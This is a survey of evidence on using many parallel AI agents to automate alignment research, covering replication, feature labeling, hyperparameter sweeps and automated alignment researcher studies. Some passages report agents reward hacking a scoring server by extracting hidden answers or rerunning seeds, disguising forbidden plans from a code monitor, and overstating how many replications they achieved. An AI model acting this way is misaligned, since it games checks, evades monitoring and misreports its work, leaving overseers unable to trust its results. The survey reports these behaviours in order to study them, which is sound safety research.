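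Some faults don't show up this way. In feature absorption, a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature fires instead. For example, a feature might fire on every European capital except Paris, because Paris has a feature of its own. Both would get sensible labels, and few test excerpts would mention Paris, so both would score well. *DECODE* points out that evaluating features one at a time fails to detect this. Someone who relied on a "deception" feature with similar exceptions could miss the cases that matter. Finding the exceptions requires comparing features with one another. Agents could divide up that work too, but only after the features have labels, and without a good way to narrow down the pairs, 30,000 features would require about 450 million comparisons.

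A full description of a feature covers both the inputs that make it fire and its effect on the model's output. *From Input to Output* gives the example of a feature that fires on words about cats but, when researchers intervene on it, makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a cat feature or a cuteness feature would describe only its input or only its effect. An agent that investigates both needs longer for each feature, but it still doesn't need to wait for the agents working on other features.

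The sequential steps come before and after the labeling. Researchers first have to train the autoencoder and decide whether its features are sensible units. Once the features are labeled, someone has to work out what the labels imply about how the model will behave. The earlier rush into interpretability went wrong at this last step, when people were improving a measure only loosely related to what they needed to know.

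### Replicating published experiments

Agents can divide replication by paper, or by claim within a paper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents could replicate results from 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one result to replicate, how closely an agent had to match it, and how much computing time the agent could use. Four agents each tried every paper once.

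An automated judge confirmed 73 successful replications in 400 attempts. When a paper came with its code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded 41 percent of the time. Without the trained model the best rate was 27 percent, and without the code it was 15 percent. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, which comes to $66 per confirmed replication. Salunkhe and colleagues tested only fairly cheap agents, leaving out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost.

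More computing time would not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29 percent of their budget on average. The agents' most common mistake was rebuilding a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The successful agents that had to rebuild something checked it before spending computing time on it. Replicating a single paper is thus a sequence of steps, from installing the software to comparing the final number, and an agent that skips one often wastes its work on the later ones. A hundred agents can replicate a hundred papers in parallel, but assigning them all to one paper would mostly make them repeat the same steps.

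The agents' own reports were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 replications, but the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, of which the judge confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the judge confirmed 27. The judge ignored these claims and traced each number back to the run that had produced it. Human graders who couldn't see its scores agreed with it fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect, and both false alarms and misses lower the score). If the judge made both errors equally often, about 13 of the 73 confirmed replications were not real, and it missed about the same number of real ones.

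Failures are harder to interpret than successes. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number too far from the paper's. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand on the same machines, so the cause could be the agent, bad luck or an error in the paper. Errors in papers are the most important thing for alignment researchers to find, but one failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence of an error.

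Several independent attempts to reproduce the same paper give better evidence than one. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried this on a much larger scale in the summer of 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers from another large conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong when someone checked them again.

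The instructions for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* required one page per claim, with links to the evidence and a "toy" label on small-scale tests, so that the logbooks could be compared. Such rules matter because agents don't always divide a paper the same way. In *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, an agent matched all 158 targets it recorded over twelve runs on four papers, but it split the same paper into different targets on repeated runs. Fixing the claims first, as Salunkhe and colleagues did, avoids that problem but adds a step that everyone has to wait for. According to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organizers reviewed the prize-winning logbooks themselves in addition to using the automated judge.

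The number of logbooks is a poor measure of how much anyone learned. One logbook in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, by JIghomena, covers an alignment paper about using probes of a model's internal activity to detect deception while the model trains on coding tasks. The experiment gave a commercial model five math problems, two of which it got right, and compared the lengths of its answers. The logbook reports that it verified none of the paper's claims. More logbooks like this one would not help answer the paper's question about deception.

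More thorough replication costs much more. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) describes a project by SAI, a group co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, that took on all 168 papers selected for talks at the same conference. SAI completed 105 reproductions but reproduced more than 80 percent of the claims for only 8 papers. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, and 17 papers cost over $100,000 each. Much of the difference from $12 is presumably because Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim.

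Agents can also compare a paper with its code, which takes less work than repeating the whole experiment. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues did this for 100 papers in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* and found 609 discrepancies in the 87 whose code they could retrieve. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7 percent incorrect, or 10 percent if trivial ones count as errors. A second agent that tried to refute each finding and precise references to the relevant lines helped keep the rate of false alarms low. That rate doesn't show how many problems the agents missed.

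Economists have already run a similar workflow on a larger scale. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied theirs to 4,452 published sets of data and code and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. Somebody then has to decide which discrepancies change a conclusion. The serial parts of replication are therefore choosing which results matter, working through the steps within each paper, and settling the disagreements at the end.

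### Hyperparameter sweeps

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before they train a model, such as how much the model changes at each step. A hyperparameter sweep tries many combinations of these settings. In alignment, a sweep might vary how heavily training penalizes dishonest answers. The unit of work is one training run with one combination of settings. If researchers choose all the combinations in advance, the runs are independent, and researchers can merge the results by picking the best score.

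But choosing them all in advance is wasteful. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours each on one GPU (the kind of chip that trains AI models) to tune a small language model, and repeated every search three times. Each trial took five minutes. The model started with an error of about 0.991 bits per byte of text (lower is better). Random search, which ignores earlier results, reached 0.9873. TPE, an older statistical method that uses earlier trials to choose the next one, reached 0.9768. TPE reduced the error almost four times as much as random search did, with 317 trials instead of 568. One reason is that 56 percent of the random trials ran out of memory. TPE learned to avoid those settings, and only 11 percent of its trials failed.

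Even a sweep, seemingly the most parallel task, benefits from running some trials in sequence. With 568 GPUs, random search could have finished in about five minutes, but TPE needs some results before it can choose trials well. A laboratory can compromise by running trials in batches. Ten batches of 32 would take 50 minutes, instead of a day for trials run one at a time, though each choice would draw on less information.

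Adding language-model agents to a sweep helps less than one might expect. Agents that Ferreira and colleagues restricted to the same 14 settings did worse than the statistical methods, and several did worse than random search. An agent that could also edit the training code did better. With Claude Opus 4.6, it reached 0.9770, about level with TPE. The best result, 0.9739, came from combining Opus 4.6 with another statistical method. Newer models may well do better, but for now a laboratory that wants a faster sweep should probably add chips before it adds agents. At the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume for a slightly older chip, each 24-hour search would cost about $48.

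Chance is a common source of wrong results in sweeps. One statistical method's results ranged from 0.9741 in its best search to 0.9829 in its worst, a bigger difference than the one between the leading methods' averages. A setting may win a sweep by luck, so researchers rerun the most promising settings with new random seeds. The reruns can all happen at once, but only after the first sweep is over. They won't catch a bad measure. For example, if the penalty for dishonesty has taught the model to recognize the honesty test, the same setting will keep winning with new seeds.

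Agents also waste a lot of computing time. In *ComputeWise* (2026), agents working on nine research tasks used 52 percent of their GPU time for necessary work and 22 percent for unnecessary work, and left the GPUs idle for the remaining 26 percent. These figures are probably worse than usual, because *ComputeWise* kept only tasks where the waste persisted, and the GPUs were simulated. Still, *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Bruss and Goldblum, 2026) describes similar trouble with agents that built models of tabular data. The agents repeatedly fixed the same bugs because an agent on one branch of the search didn't know what another had discovered. Sharing discoveries across branches was one of several changes that recovered the wasted computing time without a better language model. Improvements like these would still be available under frozen capability.

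The people running a sweep also have to decide what to vary and what to measure. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the 14 settings from the code automatically but set each one's range by hand.

### Building datasets and test environments

Many agents can share some of the work of building a dataset. To build *RECLAIM*, a dataset of 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues had an agent read 1,000 papers one at a time. For each paper, the agent identified the main claim, picked an experiment that supported it, and tried to open the code, data and trained model that its authors said they had released. It fully verified 687 papers, of which 620 were suitable. Each paper was a separate job, so a thousand agents could have done this stage in parallel.

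Researchers then drew a pool of 200 papers and checked each one by hand, two for every paper in the final set. At least 15 of the 200 were unusable because they needed a paid or closed service. Only 20 of the final 100 papers stated how much computing time the experiment needed, so the researchers had to estimate it for the rest. They describe the human effort as low, and it is low compared with reading 1,000 papers. But for a benchmark a hundred times as large, built to the same standard, people would have to check 20,000 papers.

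Merging the pieces of a dataset may require balancing them and checking for duplicates. If the 100 papers had been chosen in their natural proportions, only about a dozen would have lacked code, too few to measure how agents do without it. The researchers therefore took roughly equal numbers from each group, which they could do only after the agent had sorted the papers. Duplicates are another problem. If a hundred agents each write ten scenarios about a dishonest accountant, each set may look fine on its own even though the whole collection contains only a few distinct ideas.

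Test environments are harder to check. An environment might be an imitation office with email and files, where a model could do something it shouldn't. Petri's auditors build such environments as they go, and early versions gave the target tools with vague names like "process_financial_data" and no sign of how they might work. In one scenario the messages were dated 2024, from which a more recent model could infer that the situation was not real. Clues like these are easy to miss because the environment still runs and produces a score. Separate agents could inspect each environment for such clues, but somebody has to know what a realistic environment looks like.

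Most of the serial work is specifying what each example must contain and how to score it. It is also sensible to build a few examples first, try them on a model and fix the instructions before ordering thousands more. This pilot delays everything else, but it wastes less effort than discovering the same mistake in every example.

### Africa's four categories

These tasks are all fairly concrete. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (David Demitri Africa, March 2026) covers the whole range of alignment research and divides it into four categories by how soon AI will be able to do it. This is one researcher's judgment, and he says he has low confidence in some of it.

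Africa considers five properties of a task: whether someone can check the output cheaply, whether the task has a clear specification, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists for that kind of work, and how many fields of knowledge it combines. He thinks these tend to go together, which gives the following categories:

- Specified technical execution includes running an existing evaluation on a new model, training a sparse autoencoder with given settings, and proving a lemma when the strategy is clear. Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work in alignment within 6 to 12 months.
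- Open-ended technical work includes interpreting what a feature represents and designing a new evaluation for a specific capability. He expected steady progress here, and perhaps agents that could handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027.
- Formalization turns a vague concern into a precise question, for example by defining "deceptive alignment" well enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. He expected AI to make people perhaps twice as productive, with no dramatic change within 18 months.
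- Strategic judgment means deciding which directions are worth pursuing and how much to trust a model given mixed evidence. He suspects that AI will take over this work last.

The evidence behind these forecasts is uneven. For the first category, Africa relies on benchmark results and reports from AI companies, and he calls the evidence overwhelming. The replication results are a reason for some caution. Few research tasks are better specified than rerunning an experiment with a paper's original code, yet the best agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested managed it for only 41 percent of papers, although stronger models might have done much better. For formalization, Africa describes the quantitative evidence as thin and asks whether anyone knows of a good benchmark. He relies mostly on conversations with researchers and his own view of what is holding back the agendas he follows.

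Only some of Africa's five properties make a task easier both to automate and to divide. A clear specification does both, because an agent that knows exactly what to do has less reason to wait to hear from the others. Easy checking does too, since someone has to accept or reject a thousand results. Plentiful training data makes an agent better at a task but doesn't remove any dependency between the task's steps. Fast feedback shortens each step in a chain but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

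As a result, Africa's categories don't always match how easily a task can be divided. A long proof may belong in the easiest category even though each line depends on the one before. Interpreting features is in the second category, but it is one of the easiest tasks to split up because there are so many features. Part of formalization is parallel too. Africa suggests asking AI for 20 possible formalizations and letting a person evaluate them. Twenty agents could write one each at the same time, but this wouldn't speed up the person's evaluation.

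One project can also pass through all four categories in turn. For example, researchers might decide that deception is worth studying, define it, design a test for it, and then run the test on many models. Several agents could try different test designs, and almost any number can help run the test.

The more concrete tasks are compared below, sorted by their dependencies. The lengths are rough and depend heavily on the size of the model.

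| Task | What one piece depends on | Length of one piece | Ease of checking | What stays serial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral evaluations and audits | A written scenario | Minutes | Moderate: a judge model scores transcripts, but a flawed scenario can look fine | Deciding what to measure; redesigning the test after reading results |
| Feature labeling | A trained autoencoder, and sometimes the labels of similar features | Minutes | Easy for a label's predictions; hard for gaps between features | Choosing the units; working out what the labels imply |
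| Replication | The paper and whatever its authors released | Hours to days | Moderate for successes; hard for failures | Steps within each paper; settling conflicting results |
| Hyperparameter sweeps | Nothing if settings are fixed in advance; earlier runs if the search adapts | Minutes for small models, weeks for large ones | Easy if the measure is sound | Successive rounds of search; choosing the measure and the ranges |
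| Datasets and environments | A shared specification | Minutes to days | Moderate for one example; harder for realism and for the whole collection | Writing and piloting the specification; balancing the collection |

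## What have teams of AI agents achieved on alignment problems?

Most of the tasks discussed so far are parts of a research project, such as labeling a feature or rerunning an experiment. In two studies published in 2026, Anthropic gave teams of agents a whole alignment problem. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and revised the methods based on the results. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). In both studies the problem was outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer could score any proposed solution by an agreed measure. This let the agents hill-climb, which means repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that raise the score.

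### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to train AI systems that are much better than they are at a task, so they won't be able to tell which of the systems' answers are right. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model takes the place of the people. The weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the stronger model learns the task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

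Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, a model sees two replies from a chat assistant and predicts which one people preferred. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that gets 70 percent right has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

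Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the same task. Each agent had its own isolated computing environment, and all nine shared a forum for findings and a store for code. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. Within five days, or 800 agent-hours, their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

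This result is striking, but the comparison with people favored the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents started with the researchers' code for those methods and could invent new ones.

Many of the agents' methods are easy to understand. One, which reached 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them at half the learning rate. Another, which reached 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the strong model's predictions before training as a second source, and trains on the corrected labels. Several directions worked that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. They also report that they understood and checked the agents' solutions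 in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study for a wider audience, suggests that running enough quick experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. If so, that would help under frozen capability, where we can run more copies of a model but mostly can't improve its taste. But in this study, each idea took less than two hours of training to test, and the server scored it automatically. Few alignment problems can be tested this way, and Anthropic says it chose this one because it was unusually well suited to automation.

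### Entropy collapse

Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague research direction to start from, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. They also ran a second team of nine without these directions. It improved more slowly and finished with a lower score, though still almost three times the researchers' score of 0.23.

The undirected agents soon settled on a few similar ideas, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, the convergence of many agents on a few ideas, which makes their work redundant. To measure it, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas:

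H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the agents working in each family. If all nine agents work in the same family, H is 0 bits. If five work in one family and four in another, it is about 1 bit, and if each works in a different family, it is about 3.2 bits. The entropy of the undirected team fell quickly, while the directed team stayed spread out.

The exponent λ describes this duplication, and people reduced it a good deal with one easy change. But the evidence is a single comparison between two teams, so chance may account for part of the difference.

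During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance for the agents to carry out, and this worked much worse than giving the agents vague directions. The pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. An agent that had chosen its own idea would have dropped a bad one after the first discouraging result. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding and testing also hurt, because it pushed agents into full experiments before they had tested a small version of the idea.

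How agents shared findings also affected their performance. They did best when every finding was copied into their own environment, where they could browse it. When they had to search a database, they used keywords and missed results they hadn't known to look for. These observations, which Wen and colleagues treat as preliminary, suggest that some of what Trammell calls parallelization technology is quite simple, and that a laboratory could keep improving it while using the same models.

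### Cheating and transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. On a set of math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer. On coding problems, where the task was to judge whether a program worked, agents ran it. Some trained the same model many times with different random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up.

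None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, and the main experiment used the chat task because it was the hardest to exploit. Even so, the agents could test against the same hidden examples as often as they liked, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

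Trying the methods on new data is a better check. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding after the researchers adjusted its settings without changing the method itself. The second method they tried scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are poor for code.

In the last test, Wen and colleagues used Anthropic's own training infrastructure to apply only one method, the one that corrects the teacher's labels, to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that a better way of drawing out the model's opinions would have helped. The result is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at scale, but there is no evidence yet that they succeed.

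### Ten alignment failures

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave AARs problems closer to everyday alignment work. The AARs had to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), power seeking, and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

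Five agents, now copies of Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure. Four other agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Each AAR then repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

1. It read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also a Claude model, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model.
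4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to see.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that training had closed. If a model resisted 60 percent of jailbreaks before training and 80 percent afterward, the method closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Closing 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another gives 30 percent, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall.

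The agents produced 1,601 methods across the ten failures. For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them also appeared in Petri audits. This is better evidence of transfer than the April study had.

The gains vary in size, and the best sycophancy method, for instance, closed 26 percent of the gap. The methods may also reduce general ability. Yueh-Han and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged it, but their test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but none of the drops was large enough to fail the test.

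Methods that teams optimized on a single benchmark did little on other benchmarks. One team's best method against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) closed 71 percent of the gap on the benchmark it was optimized for, but 2 percent and minus 12 percent on two other benchmarks for the same failure. Three larger teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark and proposed 1,188 methods between them. On average, their winning methods made almost no difference on the tests they hadn't optimized for. If a benchmark is too narrow, adding agents will just produce more methods that satisfy it without solving the wider problem.

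Even with several benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard may make models little or no safer than a middling one does. For each of two failures, Yueh-Han and colleagues audited a bad method, a poor one, a middling one and the winner. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, the middling method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middling method improved on the untrained model by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Four methods for each failure are too few to settle the matter, but much of the later search may have improved the leaderboard score without making the models safer.

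Yueh-Han and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, each with at least a year of technical safety work and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. In all seven, the agents beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

But the human researchers could not iterate. They wrote down an idea for someone else to implement and never saw a result they could learn from. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it is luck. Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result still shows that a few hours of automated trial and error can beat an expert's single careful guess, which is useful to know but not very surprising.

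A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In two thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and the study reported none of the flagged methods as its result. The true rate could be higher, because the count leaves out any cheating that agents hid from the monitor.

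In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This is an encouraging sign that existing models could help align stronger ones, though the agent was optimizing for the same audit used to score the result.

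### Why directions helped in April and not in August

Yueh-Han and colleagues ran 30 teams that each started from one of the human ideas and 30 that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This result seems to conflict with the April study, where giving agents directions helped a lot.

The two studies tested different things, however. In April, each agent on the team got a different direction, which made the team's work more varied. In the main August comparison, all five agents on a team got the same idea. This tested whether experts pick better starting points than the agents do. Apparently they don't, at least for problems with a large published literature that the agents have just read.

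A smaller experiment in August more closely resembles the April one. Teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks. Seven teams got no human ideas, seven got one idea that all five agents shared, and seven got a different idea for each agent. The different ideas made the teams' early work more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. But this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or about four per agent, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. Their final scores were too close to tell apart, though the teams without human ideas were slightly ahead.

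So the directions in April kept the agents apart, while the ideas in August didn't. Several differences could explain this:

- The April directions were vague, so an agent could try many ideas without leaving its own area. The August ideas were complete proposals, and the agents had permission to abandon them if something else clearly worked better.
- The August agents read a shared survey before they started, which probably pointed them toward the same methods.
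- The tasks and the models were different, and April had only one team of each kind.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

Converging may also have been less harmful in August. The agents settled on one main training method for almost every failure. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. Scores still kept rising, and for jailbreaks and one other failure the agents switched methods partway through when a different one did better. If the literature already contains a good method, it makes sense for everyone to refine it. In April the known methods were poor, so there was more to gain from looking beyond them.

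Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. Yueh-Han and colleagues ran two more searches in which a judge model rejected any idea it didn't rate as surprising enough. The best methods from these searches scored at least as well as the usual ones. In audits, the surprising method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the surprising method for sycophancy was less safe.

### What nobody has varied

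Neither study shows how results change with the number of agents. The April team always had nine agents, and the main August teams always had five. Neither study compared five agents with fifty, or ran a single agent for as many total hours as a whole team. Each added agent would bring its own GPU time, so a simple comparison of team sizes would mix the effect of more agents with that of more computing power.

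Wen and colleagues write that thousands of AARs could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours, but their own experiment shows why this is uncertain. Nine agents shared 800 hours, so each had about 89 hours, enough to do dozens of training runs in sequence and learn from the earlier runs. Eight hundred agents would use up the same total in one hour, and many wouldn't finish a single training run, since a run could take nearly two hours. With 400 agents working for two hours, each could make about one attempt, and none could build on another's results.

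The August runs suggest that returns diminish as the search goes on. On average, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of a run. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 72 billion parameters. They found their best method by the third day, and none of the 112 submissions they made over the next 80 hours beat it. These figures only measure the effect of giving the same agents more time. They don't show whether progress slowed because the agents repeated one another's work or because good ideas ran out.

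There is slightly more evidence about whether agents should share their results. On sycophancy, a team with the shared forum closed 23.3 percent of the gap over its first 150 scored methods, while a team without it closed 17.1 percent. Each figure comes from one run, and Yueh-Han and colleagues say that results vary by more than this difference when they repeat a condition. In the same set of tests, a team that lost internet access but kept a saved literature survey closed 29.4 percent, 6.1 points more than the team with everything. Losing the internet probably didn't help, so a difference of about 6 points could easily be chance.

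Trammell has proposed an experiment that would fill the main gap. Researchers would give progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and the same amount of time. They would measure how progress depends on the number of agents and find the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Then they would improve the coordination tools and measure how far that point moves. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the effects of duplication and coordination problems from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

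Nobody appears to have run exactly this experiment, but several groups have run similar ones. The closest is *AIRA_2* (2026), which ran AI research agents with different numbers of subagents for different lengths of time and fitted a formula to the results. The formula fits well, but its diminishing returns to both subagents and time were built into the form chosen for it. That form also assumes that enough subagents can reach a perfect score in any amount of time, however short. Trammell rejects this assumption, and a good fit at modest team sizes can't show whether it holds for enormous teams.

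*AutoScientists* (2026) used almost the problem Trammell suggests, improving the training of a small language model called nanochat. Agents that organized themselves into three teams, working on the architecture, the training schedule and the optimizer, reached a given score in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. In another comparison, the teams found seven improvements and the single agent found none in 100 experiments, although one of the seven only corrected for noise in the starting score. Because the comparison counts experiments, the teams' advantage can't come merely from running more of them at once. The teams must have chosen better experiments, perhaps because they covered more kinds of change. However, the comparison includes only a single agent and one arrangement of teams.

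Other experiments measure something else or keep the team size constant:

- In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent had its own physical robot, and adding pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots.
- *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens (the units of text that models process) per agent at about eight agents. That is a measure of cost, so it doesn't show that a ninth agent adds nothing.
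- *AReaL-RSI* (2026) includes an alignment task, making models robust to jailbreaks. It compares four agents working alone, sharing experience, and sharing with specialized roles, so it varies the team's organization but not its size.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) offers one reason why progress stalls. As an agent's record of past attempts grows, its proposals become more cautious, and it stops improving well before its budget runs out. Teams of agents level off too. On four tasks, agents that forgot some of their history but still communicated with one another did 10 percent better on average than strong parallel teams. A laboratory could make this change without a better model, and doing so would presumably let more agents do useful work.

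### Divisible and sequential tasks

The broadest evidence on when teams help comes from outside alignment. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, software engineering and financial analysis. It covered 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

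Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent averaged 0.349, while a team with a coordinator averaged 0.631, which is 81 percent higher. One agent could read the news about a company while another read its official filings and a third looked at its operations, and the coordinator combined what they found.

The worst results came from PlanCraft, a set of planning problems in Minecraft. A single agent scored 0.568, and every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower. To make a wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. They spent much of their budget on messages between agents.

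Kim and colleagues rated the financial and planning tasks as almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, so complexity alone doesn't explain the contrast. Across all six sets of tasks, teams were on average 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied so much that this average is nearly useless for predicting how teams will do on any particular task.

These results support the distinction between parallel and serial work, but they don't show that adding agents makes serial work worse. Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member got fewer steps. A laboratory with spare chips could give one agent the full budget for the sequential part and leave the other agents idle or assign them to something else. The teams also had at most four agents, so the results provide little evidence about teams of a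 thousand. Most of the evidence on strongly sequential tasks comes from a single game.

Kim and colleagues report that teams whose members work independently amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not failure rates. Teams failed at tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. A coordinator that checks the work still seems worth having when a task divides well, but the case for one is weaker than the larger figures suggest.

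### Open-ended questions

All of the tasks so far have a score, but many research questions don't, and part of the work on those questions is deciding what would count as an answer.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev, 2026) describes swarms of ordinary coding agents that were given a short statement of a topic and told to make real progress and not stop. Within weeks they had produced research notes, formal proofs and paper-length drafts in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Gusev concludes that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in these areas. That may be right, but the agents worked faster than anyone could read, and the amount they produced doesn't show that the work is good without a full review, which Gusev estimates would take months.

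Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One question, which bears on alignment, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. To make sure that someone qualified checked the results, the study had the original authors grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

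The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU setups, and ran hundreds of experiments. The people running the study stepped in only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then spent most of the remaining 110 hours defending a negative result. It had tested a few signals and concluded that no such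 signal could work, which one of the authors called "a huge leap".

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of labor doesn't explain these failures. They could have started again using subagents with no memory of the failed approaches, but they rarely did, even though they used subagents all the time for other jobs. When AI reviewers criticized a draft, the agents added caveats or made smaller claims instead of designing a better experiment.

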